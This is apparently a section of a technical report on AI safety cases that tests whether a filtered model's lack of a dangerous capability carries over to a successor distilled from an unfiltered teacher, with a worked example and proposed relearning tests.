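**No rebuilding in later training.** Developers usually continue training a model after it has learned from its main corpus, so they would need to repeat the relearning tests on the finished successor and again after major updates. This fits the ordinary use of safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as documents that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. The Commission requires developers to update their public training summaries every six months, or sooner after a significant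 change in the data, but it does not require new capability tests.

Reinforcement learning could rebuild a capability even without text about the subject. When a knowledgeable grader marks a model's answers to questions on the subject right or wrong, each mark gives the model at most one bit of information. A million marks could convey up to 125 kilobytes, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. The model would probably learn much less in practice, and filtering out those questions would remove the most direct way to relearn the capability. But a model can also discover a skill by trial and error when a computer program, rather than another model, checks its answers.

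A successor may also regain the use of a capability without relearning it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use excluded knowledge when the prompt included an abstract containing it, and a model with web search could find such abstracts itself. *Safety Cases* defines an inability claim as covering any realistic deployment setting, so the developer would have to test the successor with the tools its users will have.

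### A filtered 7B model and its distilled successor

An example shows where the inference fails. Model A has seven billion parameters and resembles O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Its successor, model B, has the same design and starts from random weights. B trains on the filtered corpus and on 100 billion tokens written by model C, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. B also learns from the probabilities C assigns to possible tokens at each position.

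About 0.1% of C's text concerns the excluded subject. The developer runs the filter on C's text too, which removes 99% of the material on that subject and leaves one million tokens of it. B then goes through instruction training and reinforcement learning.

| Premise | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lacked the capability | Probably | Models like A scored near chance and resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens |
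| B inherited no capable weights | Yes | B started from random weights |
| Every teacher lacked the capability or did not express it | No | C learned the subject and can express it in text and probabilities |
| The new data excluded the subject | Not fully | About one million tokens remain |
| Later training did not rebuild the capability | Unknown | The developer has not tested B after this training |

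The inference fails, but B may still lack the capability. C and B started from different weights, so C's text on unrelated subjects may pass on very little. One million tokens may also be too few to teach a difficult subject. The developer has to test B rather than rely on A.

Outsiders might not notice the problem. If C is on the market, B's public summary would name C and link to C's summary, but C's developer would not have to say there whether it filtered out any dangerous subject. Both documents could therefore omit whether C was filtered, which decides whether the premise about teachers holds.

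The ideal oracle for B would have the same design and amount of training as B, but would learn from a perfectly filtered corpus and from a version of C that had never learned the subject. It would require retraining C, which would cost far more than training B. A is a cheaper but imperfect stand-in, because B learned from a stronger teacher and may pick up any new subject faster than A, as the Rust experiment suggests.

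One way to allow for this is to have both models learn a control subject that A, B and C all lack. Let A_x and B_x be the tokens that A and B need to reach a set score on the excluded subject, and A_c and B_c the tokens they need on the control subject. B's head start is then

(A_x / B_x) ÷ (A_c / B_c)

Suppose A needs 200 million tokens to learn the excluded subject and B needs 80 million, so B learns it 2.5 times as fast. If A needs 50 million tokens on the control subject and B needs 20 million, B is again 2.5 times as fast. Its head start is then 1, and B's general ability would explain the whole difference. If B instead needed only 20 million tokens on the excluded subject, it would learn that subject 10 times as fast as A. Its head start would be 4, and the developer should suspect that C had taught it something.

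If the control subject is an invented language, B could show a head start in virology even if C had passed on nothing dangerous, because better knowledge of ordinary biology would help B more with virology than with the language. A control from a related science would be fairer, but it would be hard to find one that C had never learned.

Deeb and Roger's test is another check and uses independent facts from the excluded subject. If B did clearly better than A on the held-out facts, B probably learned some of them from C. With 157 held-out four-option questions, two models that were both guessing could easily score up to about 10 percentage points apart by chance. The developer would need about 1,600 questions to reduce that margin to three points.

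A relearning test compares how fast B learns the subject with how fast an oracle, a model that never knew it, does. The red team's proxy tasks measure what B can do after fine-tuning. Neither test measures whether B could do harm, and their results can differ. B might relearn faster than the oracle but still fail every proxy task, and the developer could then claim that B lacks the capability, but not that the subject is completely absent. B might also relearn no faster than the oracle but pass the tasks after enough fine-tuning, because a capable model can learn a subject from scratch. In that case, the developer could claim that C gave B no head start, but not that B would be safe if someone able to train it had access to it.

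A developer without enough compute for a full oracle could train smaller pairs of students. Two models with a tenth of B's parameters and a tenth of its training text would together need about a fiftieth as much compute as one full-sized student, not counting the compute for the teachers. Training several pairs at different sizes would show whether the head start grows with scale. Applying the result to a full-sized student would still be an extrapolation, because a larger student might learn from C's remaining million tokens what the smaller ones could not.
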